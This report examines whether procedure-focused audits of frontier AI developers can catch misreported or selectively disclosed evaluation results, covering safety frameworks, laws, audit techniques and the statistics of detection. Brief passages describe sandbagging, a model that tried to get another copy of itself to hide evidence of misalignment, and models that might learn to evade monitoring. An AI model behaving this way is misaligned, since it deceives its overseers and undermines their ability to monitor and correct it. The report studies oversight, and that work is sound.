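# How well procedure-focused audits of AI developers detect misreported evaluation results and selective disclosure

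## Safety frameworks, evaluation reports and the audits that check them

A safety framework is an AI developer's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for, when it tests, and what it does if a model crosses a threshold. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by May 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework. These frameworks typically deal with catastrophic harm, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or run a large cyberattack, or that escapes human control.

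Many frameworks use if-then rules. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 2.2, effective May 2025), one threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a model reached this threshold, or if Anthropic could not show that the model was far enough below it, the company had to strengthen its protections against misuse and theft.

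Developers run evaluations to test what a model can do or tends to do under stated conditions. An evaluation might be a set of questions about laboratory work or a software task that the model has to finish alone. The same model can score very differently depending on the tools it has, the number of attempts it gets, and how hard the testers work to draw out its best performance (elicitation).

Version 2.2 required a full round of testing when a model was markedly stronger than the last one fully tested, or after six months of accumulated improvements. Staff then wrote up the findings in a Capability Report. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer used that report to decide whether the model was safely below the threshold. If they chose to release the model, they told the board before doing so.

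The public sees this mostly through the system card, a report that a developer publishes with a model, giving its evaluation results and safety decisions. Anthropic now also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated July 2026. Each Risk Report covers the company's models together and argues for an overall level of risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, bases its case about misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developers did not intend) on eight numbered claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

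### Why outsiders take the results on trust

A system card typically gives readers a score and a short account of how the developer got it. The company keeps the full transcripts, the scoring scripts and any unreported runs internal. Homewood and colleagues describe a knowledge gap between the people who implement a framework and nearly everyone else, including senior managers, board members, staff with limited visibility, governments and the public.

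Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two good reasons for some of the secrecy: some safety information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The company's 2026 policy also allows it to redact parts of a Risk Report because of legal obligations or personal privacy. Anthropic undertakes to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly, so readers learn where information is missing but usually not what it is.

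Outsiders often cannot repeat a dangerous-capability test either. Anthropic's 2025 policy required testing on versions of the model without the safety training that makes it refuse harmful requests, because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. The public gets the version that refuses. If an outsider put the same questions to that version, a low score may reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability, so it would neither confirm nor refute the developer's published score.

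Specialist institutes can do better, but usually only if the developer gives them the model. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

### Compliance, adequacy and truth

Suppose a system card contained this invented sentence:

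> We ran our biological-weapons evaluation on the final model before release, as our framework requires; the model scored 31%, below our threshold of 50%.

A compliance review, as Homewood and colleagues call it, checks whether the developer did what its framework prescribes. For example, the auditor checks whether someone ran the required evaluation on the final model before the release date, and whether the score reached the person who had to sign off. Dated records and a few interviews can largely settle these questions. Homewood and colleagues distinguish this from an adequacy review, in which the reviewer judges whether the framework, and the way the company applies it, are good enough to contain the risk. An adequacy reviewer would ask where the 50% figure came from, and whether a question-and-answer test is good evidence of what a person could do with a model at a laboratory bench.

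An auditor can confirm that a developer followed every prescribed step and chose a sensible threshold without establishing that the model scored the reported 31%. The scoring script might have marked every answer cut off by a time limit as wrong, and the correct figure would be 54%. Or 31% might be right for the published run, but the team might have run the evaluation five times with different prompts, got more than 50% in two of the runs, and published only the lowest score. A reader who knew about the other runs would draw the opposite conclusion.

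The reported 31% can also be correct even though the developer broke its framework, for example if the team ran the test two days after release. Even if the developer followed its framework and reported the correct score, the evaluation gives the public almost no information about risk if its questions came from a textbook that any student owns.

An audit of procedures can also provide some evidence that the reported results are correct. For example, if a framework requires a second analyst to recompute every score, an auditor who confirms that this happened gains some confidence in the scores. But that confidence depends on the developer including the step in its framework, and on the analyst having done the work that the record describes.

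In a procedure-focused audit, an outside auditor checks compliance, meaning whether the developer followed its documented steps, but does not independently test the results those steps produced.

### Anthropic's promise of a procedural review

In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic explicitly committed to this kind of audit. About once a year, it would commission a third party to assess whether it had kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The review would "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Anthropic said it expected to revise the list of commitments under review over time, because nobody had yet done such a review for a policy of this type. It also said it would carry out similar internal reviews more often.

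The promise remains in version 3.4 with almost the same wording. Anthropic has dropped the remark about revising the list and made the internal reviews a separate item.

Neither version defines "substantive outcomes". The natural reading is that the reviewer would not judge whether Anthropic's conclusions about its models are right. The commitments in version 3.4 suggest that the reviewer would still check matters such as whether Anthropic published a Risk Report within six months of the previous one, whether it shared the final, unredacted report with at least 200 employees, whether the board received quarterly updates on reports of noncompliance, and whether Anthropic published each new version of the policy by the date it took effect, with a record of the changes. A reviewer could confirm all four without reading any evaluation logs.

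No published review of this kind has come to light. Anthropic keeps a public log of developments under the policy (Anthropic, 2026). In mid-2026, the log listed the policy's successive versions since September 2023, a revised procedure for staff to report noncompliance, and a report on the risk of sabotage by one of the company's models, but no outside procedural review. This is weak evidence that none took place, because Anthropic promised to commission a review but not to publish it.

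The log does contain the results of a self-review that Anthropic published in October 2024. The company listed four areas in which it had fallen short of the letter of its policy, and judged the risk from all of them minimal. For example, it finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to work through its reasoning before it answers. The lateness was purely procedural, but a model tested without those techniques may score lower than it could. Checking whether the company had followed its policy therefore gave a reason to doubt a result, so procedural reviews can have some bearing on the truth of what a developer reports.

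Version 3.4 also requires Anthropic, under certain conditions, to obtain another kind of outside check. External reviewers receive a Risk Report with few or no redactions and comment publicly on whether it contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree with it, and whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. This is mostly a review of adequacy, with some attention to completeness because reviewers can see material redacted from the public version. The list of topics they must cover does not require them to rerun any evaluations.

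In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, access similar to an employee's. The team has six members, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR had worked on several reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports over the previous year. With the new access, the team could in principle examine the evidence behind a result as well as the reasoning built on it, which would go well beyond a procedure-focused audit.

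### What other developers have promised

Such commitments were rare in 2025. Homewood and colleagues named only Anthropic and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, as having committed to outside compliance reviews of their frameworks. OpenAI had made a narrower commitment to third-party audits of its security controls. An auditor of security controls examines how well a company guards its models and systems, and would have no particular reason to look at the scores in a system card.

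In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Provisions for independent internal checks were particularly sparse. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero, though Anthropic scored 75%.

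Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and they caution that documented commitments may not reflect what companies actually do. They also judged much of the wording of these commitments too vague for an outsider to determine whether a company had kept them. Where the wording is that vague, a compliance auditor has little to check against.

### What the law and the White House accord require

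California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and makes compliance with it, previously voluntary, a legal obligation. Stelling and colleagues note that the Act allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, although what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

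As enacted, the act also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and forbids large developers to make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks (section 22757.12(e)). Large developers face the same maximum fine for either. The act exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, which should cover most honest mistakes. It is less clear whether publishing an accurate score while omitting less flattering ones counts as "misleading".

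The act as enacted does not require an independent audit of either the steps a developer takes or its results. A developer has to describe how it uses third parties to assess risk, but detecting false statements falls largely to the state's attorney general and to employees, whom the act protects if they report certain dangers or violations. How well this works will depend on choices California makes as it implements the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, examines those choices.

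The European Union goes further towards checking results. Its AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and providers can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must supply the EU's AI Office with frameworks that meet set criteria. Homewood and colleagues record that the third draft of the Code recommended that companies assess whether they will adhere to their frameworks. The final Code, of July 2025, also expects signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models, with some exceptions. A large gap between an outside evaluator's score and the developer's own would call for an explanation, although the outside score does not prove that the developer's is right. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in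 answer to a formal request. Because incomplete information is covered, the penalty extends to some cases in which everything the provider said was true.

In the United States, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is a voluntary arrangement between the Trump administration and six technology companies. The Associated Press (September 2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, described its contents as internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Anthropic, one of the signatories, describes it as a pledge to partner with independent external "auditors or evaluators". On that description, a company could honour the pledge by hiring either an evaluator, who tests models, or an auditor, who may look only at procedures. The accord is not legally enforceable, so it adds no penalty for a false statement.

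Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by the start of December 2026, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. States have been making their own rules, and California's act is only one that a developer may have to follow. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think the states may continue to move faster than Congress after the Democratic victories in the midterm elections.

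A pending federal bill could affect what states can require on audits. The FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced in July 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" concerning third-party audits, risk transparency and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, released an outline under which more protective state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text had not appeared by the end of the month.

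Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for considerably more than this. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that under Amodei's late November 2026 proposal, government agencies or licensed third parties would run mandatory tests of frontier models, and regulators could block a release, or even internal training, if they found the risk unacceptable. Independent evaluators would also have access to a company's internal operations to assess whether its safety practices are adequate.

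## How a procedure-focused audit is carried out

When Homewood and colleagues studied compliance reviews of safety frameworks in 2025, there seemed to be no practical guidance on how to conduct one. Their proposals fill part of that gap, and financial auditing fills more of it, because accountants have long experience of checking whether companies follow their own procedures. An audit based on both could have six steps: the auditor fixes the scope, turns commitments into controls, requests records, tests the controls, grades the exceptions and writes the report.

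Suppose a developer has made this invented commitment:

> We will test each new frontier model for biological-weapons capability before release, with realistic effort to draw the capability out.

### Fixing the scope

The auditor and the company first agree on which version of the framework applies and which period, models, and commitments the audit will cover. Companies revise their frameworks, so if a company adopted a new version in July, the auditor has to judge a model released in May against the old one.

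The wording of the commitment partly determines the audit's scope. A commitment to test models "before release" doesn't cover a model that the company uses only internally, so a compliance auditor would have no breach to report if nobody tested it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that audits should also cover internal use, since a model can cause harm without being released.

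The parties must also decide when to hold the audit. Homewood and colleagues point out that a company that can choose the date may wait until its compliance looks good. If the audit is held on a fixed date each year, staff may behave better for a few weeks around it. An audit before each major release would prompt that better behaviour when it is most useful, but it could delay the release, so companies are likely to resist it.

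### Turning the commitment into controls

An auditor could grade the commitment as written. Homewood and colleagues list three possible scales: pass or fail, a degree of compliance (such as "partially compliant"), or the reviewer's degree of confidence that the company complied. Grading this way is cheap, and outsiders can match each grade to a sentence in the public framework. But two competent auditors could easily disagree about whether a week of prompting by three people was "realistic effort".

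Alternatively, the company or a firm it hires can translate the framework into controls. A control is a specific, checkable step that puts a commitment into practice and has an owner and a record. The company lists the outcomes needed to keep each commitment, finds or designs controls for each outcome, and has them running before the review. The auditor then tests a random set of controls for each outcome. Homewood and colleagues give the example of keeping a safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe) accurate after deployment. Their mock controls include naming two staff members to monitor the safety case and reviewing the threats it covers every quarter. For each control, the auditor gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the company has implemented it.

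Their third option is a process-maturity framework, in which the auditor rates each process on a five-level scale from "reactive" to "optimized". The company usually aims for level three, where it has fully defined the process and carries it out consistently. For a commitment to forecast when models will reach dangerous capabilities, level one means little or no forecasting, and level three means regular forecasts that inform management decisions. At level five, the company's forecasts consistently match those of the best human forecasters, and a reviewer can recompute their accuracy. Homewood and colleagues think this approach probably goes beyond what a compliance review needs. It also fits the biological-weapons commitment poorly, because a company could have a mature testing process and still skip the test for one model.

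A control framework for the biological-weapons commitment might contain these five controls:

| Control | Record that would satisfy the auditor | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A release manager registers every model due for release and decides whether it is a "new frontier model" | The register, with a dated reason for each decision | Whether a model registered as a minor update was in fact much more capable |
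| A biosecurity specialist approves a test plan and a threshold before testing starts | The plan, its version history and the dated approval | Whether the tests measure what someone would need to make a weapon |
| Testers run the full plan on the final model and on a version without refusal training | Run logs with model identifiers, settings and dates | Whether the scores are right, and whether anyone made other runs |
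| Testers work through a minimum list of elicitation techniques | A log of the prompts, tools, attempts and hours for each technique | Whether a better team would have got more out of the model |
| The release system stays locked until a named executive has received the results and signed | The time-stamped approval | Whether the executive understood the results |

Whoever writes the controls has a lot of influence over the audit's outcome. "Realistic effort" has become a minimum list of techniques, and if that list contains two items rather than twenty, a company can pass with a weak attempt at elicitation.

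Even a long list of techniques would not show whether the testers tried hard enough. The auditor can learn from the log that the testers tried each technique and how long they spent on it, but not how close they came to the most the model can do. Nobody at the company knows that either, so it can't be found in any internal record. If another team tried harder and got a much higher score, that would show that the original effort fell short. A similar score would be only modest evidence that the effort was adequate.

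### Requesting the records

Homewood and colleagues sort the information an auditor might request into four kinds.

Structural information is about how the company intends to govern itself, and includes organisation charts, board minutes and signed statements from management. In the example, the auditor could use it to confirm that the company has a release manager and that the board heard about the test results. Procedural information is about how the company puts those intentions into practice, and includes process documents, internal reports and approval emails. It would give the auditor most of what they need on the test plan and the final sign-off.

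To find out what staff do from day to day, the auditor needs operational information: interviews, meetings, message threads, and walkthroughs in which the auditor follows one piece of work from start to finish. The auditor might learn from these that the testers fill in the elicitation log from memory a month later. Checking the run logs requires technical information, which includes evaluation results, system logs, access to the models and any tests the auditor runs. Homewood and colleagues rate evaluation results and system logs as highly confidential, so a company is likely to be especially reluctant to share them.

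The company usually supplies the records, and they may be incomplete even if everyone is honest. If the release manager forgot to register a model, an auditor who works only from the register will never ask about it. In financial audits, an auditor who relies on information from the company has to test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the company's controls over it. An auditor of an AI developer could compare the register with the models available to customers. To find evaluation runs missing from the company's logs, the auditor needs a more elaborate test that starts from an independent record of everything the company ran.

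Brundage and colleagues grade audits partly by how much the auditors depend on the company. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) range from limited confidence in the audit's conclusion at AAL-1 to very high confidence at AAL-4. Auditors rely more on what the company tells them at the lower levels, while at AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. An audit that relies on documents the company selected would presumably rank near the bottom of this scale.

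### Testing the controls

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for audits of public companies in the United States. Its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, covers seven techniques, four of which matter most here. The control that locks the release system can illustrate all four.

Inquiry means asking knowledgeable people inside or outside the company for information. The auditor asks the release manager how the lock works and who can override it. Under the PCAOB's standard, an auditor cannot conclude that a control is effective solely by asking company staff.

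Observation means watching other people carry out a procedure. The auditor might sit with the release team while it launches a model. This provides good evidence about that launch but weaker evidence about other launches, partly because people may follow a procedure more carefully when someone is watching.

Inspection means examining records or physical assets. The auditor compares the time stamps on the approvals for the year's releases with the release times. The value of this evidence depends on where the records came from and how easily someone could have changed them. The PCAOB does not expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents, but they must do further work if something suggests a document is not genuine.

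In reperformance, the auditor independently carries out a procedure or control that company staff originally performed. To test the lock, for example, the auditor could try to release a dummy model without a signature. The PCAOB treats checking a company's arithmetic as a separate technique called recalculation. For AI evaluations, it is simpler to count both as reperformance. The auditor runs the test again, or recomputes the score from the raw data, and compares the result with the company's.

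A procedure-focused audit normally relies on inquiry and inspection, with some observation. The auditor may also reperform a control, as with the dummy release, but does not rerun the evaluation itself. Financial auditors distinguish tests of controls, which examine whether a company's safeguards work, from substantive procedures, which examine the figures themselves. The same technique can serve either purpose, but a procedure-focused audit consists almost entirely of tests of controls.

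The nearest financial equivalent is an audit of a company's internal controls over financial reporting. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, US auditors combine that work with an audit of the financial statements, so they examine the figures as well as the controls meant to keep them right. The procedural review that Anthropic has promised covers only the procedures.

Rerunning an evaluation can expose problems that a review of its design would miss. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models, reports that replication can reveal errors in how the developer carried out a test, biases in the scoring, and scores that shift with small changes to the prompt. However, replication is expensive and requires a nearly identical model and full documentation of the original test, which the Forum says are often difficult to obtain. Assessors therefore tend to repeat only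 evaluations whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Because a model's results also vary from run to run, assessors need statistics to compare the original score with the new one.

The auditor must also decide how many items to check. If a developer releases only a few frontier models in a year, the auditor can reasonably check the approval for every one. Run logs may contain many thousands of entries, so the auditor would probably sample them and accept some chance of missing a rare breach. The auditor could instead pick out suspicious entries, such as runs stopped early. This may be a better way to find problems, but under the PCAOB's standard the auditor could not project the findings to the rest of the log.

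A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to prefer a low score on a dangerous-capability test. To check whether the reported score is too low, the auditor has to read the answers the developer marked wrong, because checking only those marked correct can reveal only a score that is too high.

### Grading the exceptions and writing the report

An exception is a case where a control did not operate as described, or where the auditor cannot find evidence that it did. Suppose the developer released four models in the year, and the auditor finds signed approvals for all four. For one model, however, the specialist approved the test plan two days after testing began. For another, the testers left out a technique on the minimum list.

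On a pass-or-fail scale, the company has failed two controls, but that result doesn't show how much either failure matters. The late approval was probably harmless if the version history shows that the plan did not change during the two days, but it could be the most important finding in the audit if someone raised the threshold after seeing early scores. The missing technique matters more if the model scored just below the threshold than if it scored far below it. Even a procedural auditor therefore needs to look at the scores and understand roughly what they mean to judge how serious each exception is.

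Some findings will not fit either category, for example because records are missing or a tester's account conflicts with the log. The PCAOB's standard requires auditors to do whatever further work is needed to resolve such a conflict. If the auditor of a safety framework cannot resolve one, or a commitment is too vague to assess, the auditor should report "could not determine". If that counted as a pass, a company could look better by keeping fewer records.

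Brundage and colleagues recommend that an audit report state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. They would let the company correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. They also want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, so that the finding lapses when those assumptions stop holding. This matters because AI developers can change a model or the software around it within days of the auditor's visit.

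Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company decide before the review which actions, such as releasing a model or starting a training run, it would delay if the auditor found it noncompliant. Otherwise, the company can receive a bad report and still release its next model on schedule. But the prospect of a delay also gives staff a reason to fix problems quickly and inadequately.

### Smaller and larger versions of the audit

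Homewood and colleagues combine these choices into three designs:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in several fields |
| Information | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four kinds |
| Assessment | The framework as written | A light control framework | A detailed control framework |
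| Disclosure | A public statement that the review took place | Overall result in public, summary to key stakeholders in private | Summary in public, detailed results to key stakeholders in private |
| Response to noncompliance | No delays | Some actions wait until the company complies in a few key areas | Some actions wait until the company complies in a wider set of key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

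The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) know how to run compliance reviews but have little expertise in frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR understand frontier AI but have little expertise in compliance reviews, which is why the middle column pairs the two.

For the biological-weapons commitment, an auditor under the minimalist design might read the system card and the board minutes and confirm that the company says it ran the test. Under the more ambitious design, the auditor would also see the test plan and the approvals, and could ask the testers how they filled in the elicitation log. Only the comprehensive design reliably gives the auditor the run logs and scores. It may also allow the auditor to test the model, but the audit would then no longer be purely procedure-focused.

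Companies can mix elements from different columns, within limits. Hiring an evaluation firm to read organisation charts makes little sense, and an auditor who sees only structural information can make little use of a control framework. Homewood and colleagues believe that leading developers could manage either of the two smaller designs for a first review.

### Certification to ISO/IEC 42001

Companies can already obtain one kind of ready-made procedural audit, which checks them against ISO/IEC 42001. This standard, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages its work on AI. It requires the organisation to set policies, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and have senior management review the results. An annex lists possible controls, and the organisation must justify any that it leaves out.

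An outside certifier first reviews the organisation's documents, then uses interviews and records to check that the organisation operates the system they describe. Periodic follow-up visits keep the certificate valid. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained certification, and Amazon Web Services had announced a certificate for several of its AI services a few months earlier.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate applies to a management system within a stated scope. It does not certify that any model is safe or that any published score is correct. The standard sets no thresholds for dangerous capabilities and does not require a biological-weapons evaluation, though a certifier might confirm that a developer has a documented process for testing its models and keeps records of the tests. The certifier would not necessarily check the commitments in the developer's own safety framework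 unless the developer had included them in the management system.

Outsiders may learn little more than that a developer was certified. Homewood and colleagues note that technology companies commonly advertise certificates for security standards but release the underlying reports only under confidentiality agreements. They also observe that the specialist firms auditing against ISO 42001 know more about applications built on AI models than about the models themselves.

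### METR's assurance checklist for GPT-5

METR used a very different kind of checklist when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. Over three weeks, it tested whether the model could greatly speed up AI research, sabotage AI development or survive on its own outside human control. This was not a procedure-focused audit, because METR ran its own tests. But the results could have been misleading if, for instance, OpenAI had trained the model in a way that hid its abilities, so METR asked OpenAI about matters it could not see from outside.

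In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI published three assumptions that METR considered important, with summaries of its own supporting statements:

- OpenAI had not trained the model in a way that would make METR's results misleading. OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities. It also stated that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering.
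- The model was unlikely to be far better than earlier ones at sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests) or at sabotaging research. OpenAI stated that the measured capabilities fitted the trend expected from greater computing power, and that it had no particular reason to think the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR assumed.
- METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's own researchers had seen. OpenAI stated that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results, and of no elicitation techniques or internal tools that would drastically improve the model's performance.

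The statement about elicitation addresses the gap in the biological-weapons example. An outside tester cannot know whether the developer has better elicitation techniques, but can ask it to state in writing that it does not. A specific false statement would be harder to excuse than silence.

METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says OpenAI's answers to the checklist increased METR's confidence that the measured capabilities were not misleading. In auditing terms, though, the checklist is inquiry, and the answers resemble the signed statements auditors obtain from management. METR's own tests supported some of the answers. METR could check whether GPT-5's performance was on trend, and an automated review of 789 runs found no clear evidence of sandbagging. It had no comparable way to test OpenAI's statements about training.

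METR stated this limit explicitly a few months later, when it evaluated another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a similar list. METR wrote that it had "not independently verified these statements" and had assumed that they were true. For GPT-5, OpenAI wrote in its system card that METR had requested and reviewed background information, but did not say that METR had checked it against OpenAI's records.

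Two changes in the later list show how much wording can matter. OpenAI no longer stated that it knew of no techniques that would drastically improve performance, but that it had shared any such techniques with METR, which leaves open whether there were any. OpenAI also added statements about how it used the model internally, including that the model could not perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. An auditor with access to permission settings and system logs could test that last claim fairly directly.

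METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that, for its first Frontier Risk Report, METR received more than assurances from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It had access to their most capable internal models and some non-public information about how the companies used them. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI updated its answers to key claims from the Frontier Risk Report's questionnaire and shared incidents that its internal monitoring had caught. In some of these, the model had tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

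METR (2026) found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour, but cautioned against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It worried more that future models might produce fewer incidents because they had learned to evade the monitoring. METR said evaluators could not rule this out with traditional pre-release tests and would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

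## What a passed audit shows

When an auditor reports that a developer followed every required step, readers will probably trust the developer's published scores more. How much more they should trust them depends on how often a developer with a wrong score would also pass. If nearly all such developers would pass, a pass is weak evidence that the score is correct, however careful the auditor was.

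The problem is most serious when someone at the developer wants to mislead the auditor. The hypothetical system card from earlier reported that the model scored 31% on a biological-weapons evaluation, below the 50% threshold. Suppose the model actually scored 54%, and a manager published 31% to keep the release on schedule.

### The argument about deception

The argument that a procedure-focused audit would probably miss this has three premises and a conclusion:

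1. The auditor compares the developer's records with the steps its framework requires.
2. The developer writes those records.
3. Someone who misreports a result can also write a record that meets the requirements, or leave no record at all.
4. A developer is therefore nearly as likely to pass when it has misreported a result as when it has reported the result correctly.

Comparing records can expose a false score. An auditor who has both the run log and the system card would notice if the log showed 54% and the card 31%. To prevent this, the manager would have to alter the log too or keep it out of the audit's scope. An auditor who sees only structural information, as in the minimalist design of Homewood and colleagues, would read board minutes that repeat the 31% the manager gave the board, so the manager would not need to forge any records.

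The developer supplies most of the evidence. According to the Carnegie Endowment's report *Trust but Verify*, California's law relies on developers to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify what the companies claim.

But some records are created automatically. Evaluation software can log each run, a computing cluster can track which jobs used which chips, and an email server dates each approval. To change 54% to 31% after the run, the manager might have to alter records in several systems consistently, perhaps without permission to edit any of them. This is a serious obstacle to a late cover-up, but less so for someone who plans ahead, because the developer decides what its systems log and how long it keeps the logs.

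Automatic logs help only if someone collects and reads them. After incidents in Anthropic's evaluation environments in 2026, the office of US Rep. Casar asked in a follow-up letter whether anyone had collected network logs from those environments and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them.

Sometimes an outside company holds part of the evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes one biological test of Claude Mythos 5.1 for which Anthropic sent the model's outputs to Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, for grading. An auditor could ask Dyno for the grades and compare them with the published ones. But Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of the model in-house.

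A further objection is that forgery takes several people, and any of them might talk. Suppose each person who knows about a deception has an independent 10% chance of telling the auditor. The auditor then has a 41% chance of hearing about it if five people know, but only a 10% chance if one person knows.

The number of people who have to know about misreporting depends on where it starts. Rewriting the logs, the approval and the final report could take five people. But a single researcher could set the scoring script to mark ambiguous answers as wrong, and everyone who handled the score afterwards would record a false number without knowing it.

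Interviews could expose some of this. Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees may tell reviewers about compliance problems they have not shared with senior management, but warn that employees may censor themselves. Even honest employees misremember things, so an auditor can't treat every inconsistency as a sign of deception.

Employees may also fear for their jobs. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them said they believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, which carries CNBC's reporting. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, each of them is less likely to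 tell an auditor about a deception, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

Finally, the prospect of an audit may discourage people from misreporting results. Research that Homewood and colleagues cite suggests that employees tend to perform better and become more accountable to colleagues, managers and auditors when they expect an audit. But this evidence is about ordinary diligence, and someone who has already decided to deceive the auditor will care more about the chance of getting caught.

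On balance, the argument holds up well for small manipulations early in the process, which need few accomplices and leave normal-looking records, but it is much weaker for a cover-up that begins after several automatic systems have logged the true result.

### What sampling can find

Auditors often check only a sample of records. If a fraction p of the records is deficient and the auditor picks n at random, the probability of finding at least one deficient record is:

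1 − (1 − p)^n

Each record is sound with probability 1 − p, so all n sampled records are sound with probability (1 − p)^n. The formula assumes that the auditor samples only a small share of the records and recognises any deficient record in the sample.

If 5% of the records are deficient and the auditor samples 25, the probability of finding at least one deficient record is 72%. The auditor would need to sample 59 to raise it to 95%. This calculation is a reasonable model for deficiencies that anyone can see on the page, such as a missing signature or a late approval.

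A forger, by contrast, tries to make the record look sound. Suppose the 5% of records that are deficient are forged, and the auditor recognises each forgery only 5% of the time. Each sampled record then has a 0.25% chance (0.05 × 0.05) of revealing a forgery. The chance of catching at least one in a sample of 25 falls to about 6%, and the auditor would need a sample of nearly 1,200 to reach 95%.

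An auditor who reads every record can still miss forgeries. If five of a developer's 100 records are forged and the auditor recognises each forgery only 5% of the time, an auditor who reads all 100 has a 23% chance of catching at least one. A better way to recognise forgeries, such as comparing the records with a log the developer cannot edit, would help more than a larger sample.

A developer may also need far fewer forgeries than this. If one false record among 200 is enough to misreport a score, a sample of 25 will include it one time in eight. With the same 5% recognition rate, the auditor would catch it in fewer than 1% of audits. The 5% is an invented figure. The true rate for AI evaluation records is unknown and probably varies a lot with the auditor's expertise and the quality of the forgery.

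### What a pass does to the probability of misreporting

Bayes' rule shows how much a pass should change a reader's mind. Let M mean that a report contains a materially misreported result, one wrong enough to change a reader's conclusion. Then:

P(M | pass) = P(pass | M) × P(M) / [P(pass | M) × P(M) + P(pass | not M) × P(not M)]

Here P(M) is the probability of misreporting before the audit, and P(M | pass) is the probability after a pass.

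As a hypothetical example of this rule, suppose auditors examine 1,000 reports, of which 100 (10%) are materially misreported. Of the 900 honest reports, 855 (95%) pass, and the rest fail for reasons that don't affect the results, such as a late approval. If 90% of the misreported reports also pass, then 90 of the 945 passing reports are misreported. A pass therefore lowers the probability of misreporting only from 10% to about 9.5%.

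If only 30% of the misreported reports pass, there are 885 passes, and 30 of them are misreported. The probability falls to 3.4%, so a reader learns much more from a pass. With the same starting point, the results for four different audits are:

| Share of misreported reports that pass | Probability of misreporting after a pass | Probability of misreporting after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 10% |
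| 90% | 9.5% | 18% |
| 30% | 3.4% | 61% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 68% |

If reports with misreported results pass an audit as often as honest reports do, the audit result gives readers no information about misreporting, even if the audit is strict about signatures and dates. A fail can be worth investigating even when a pass provides little information. In the second row, a fail nearly doubles the probability of misreporting.

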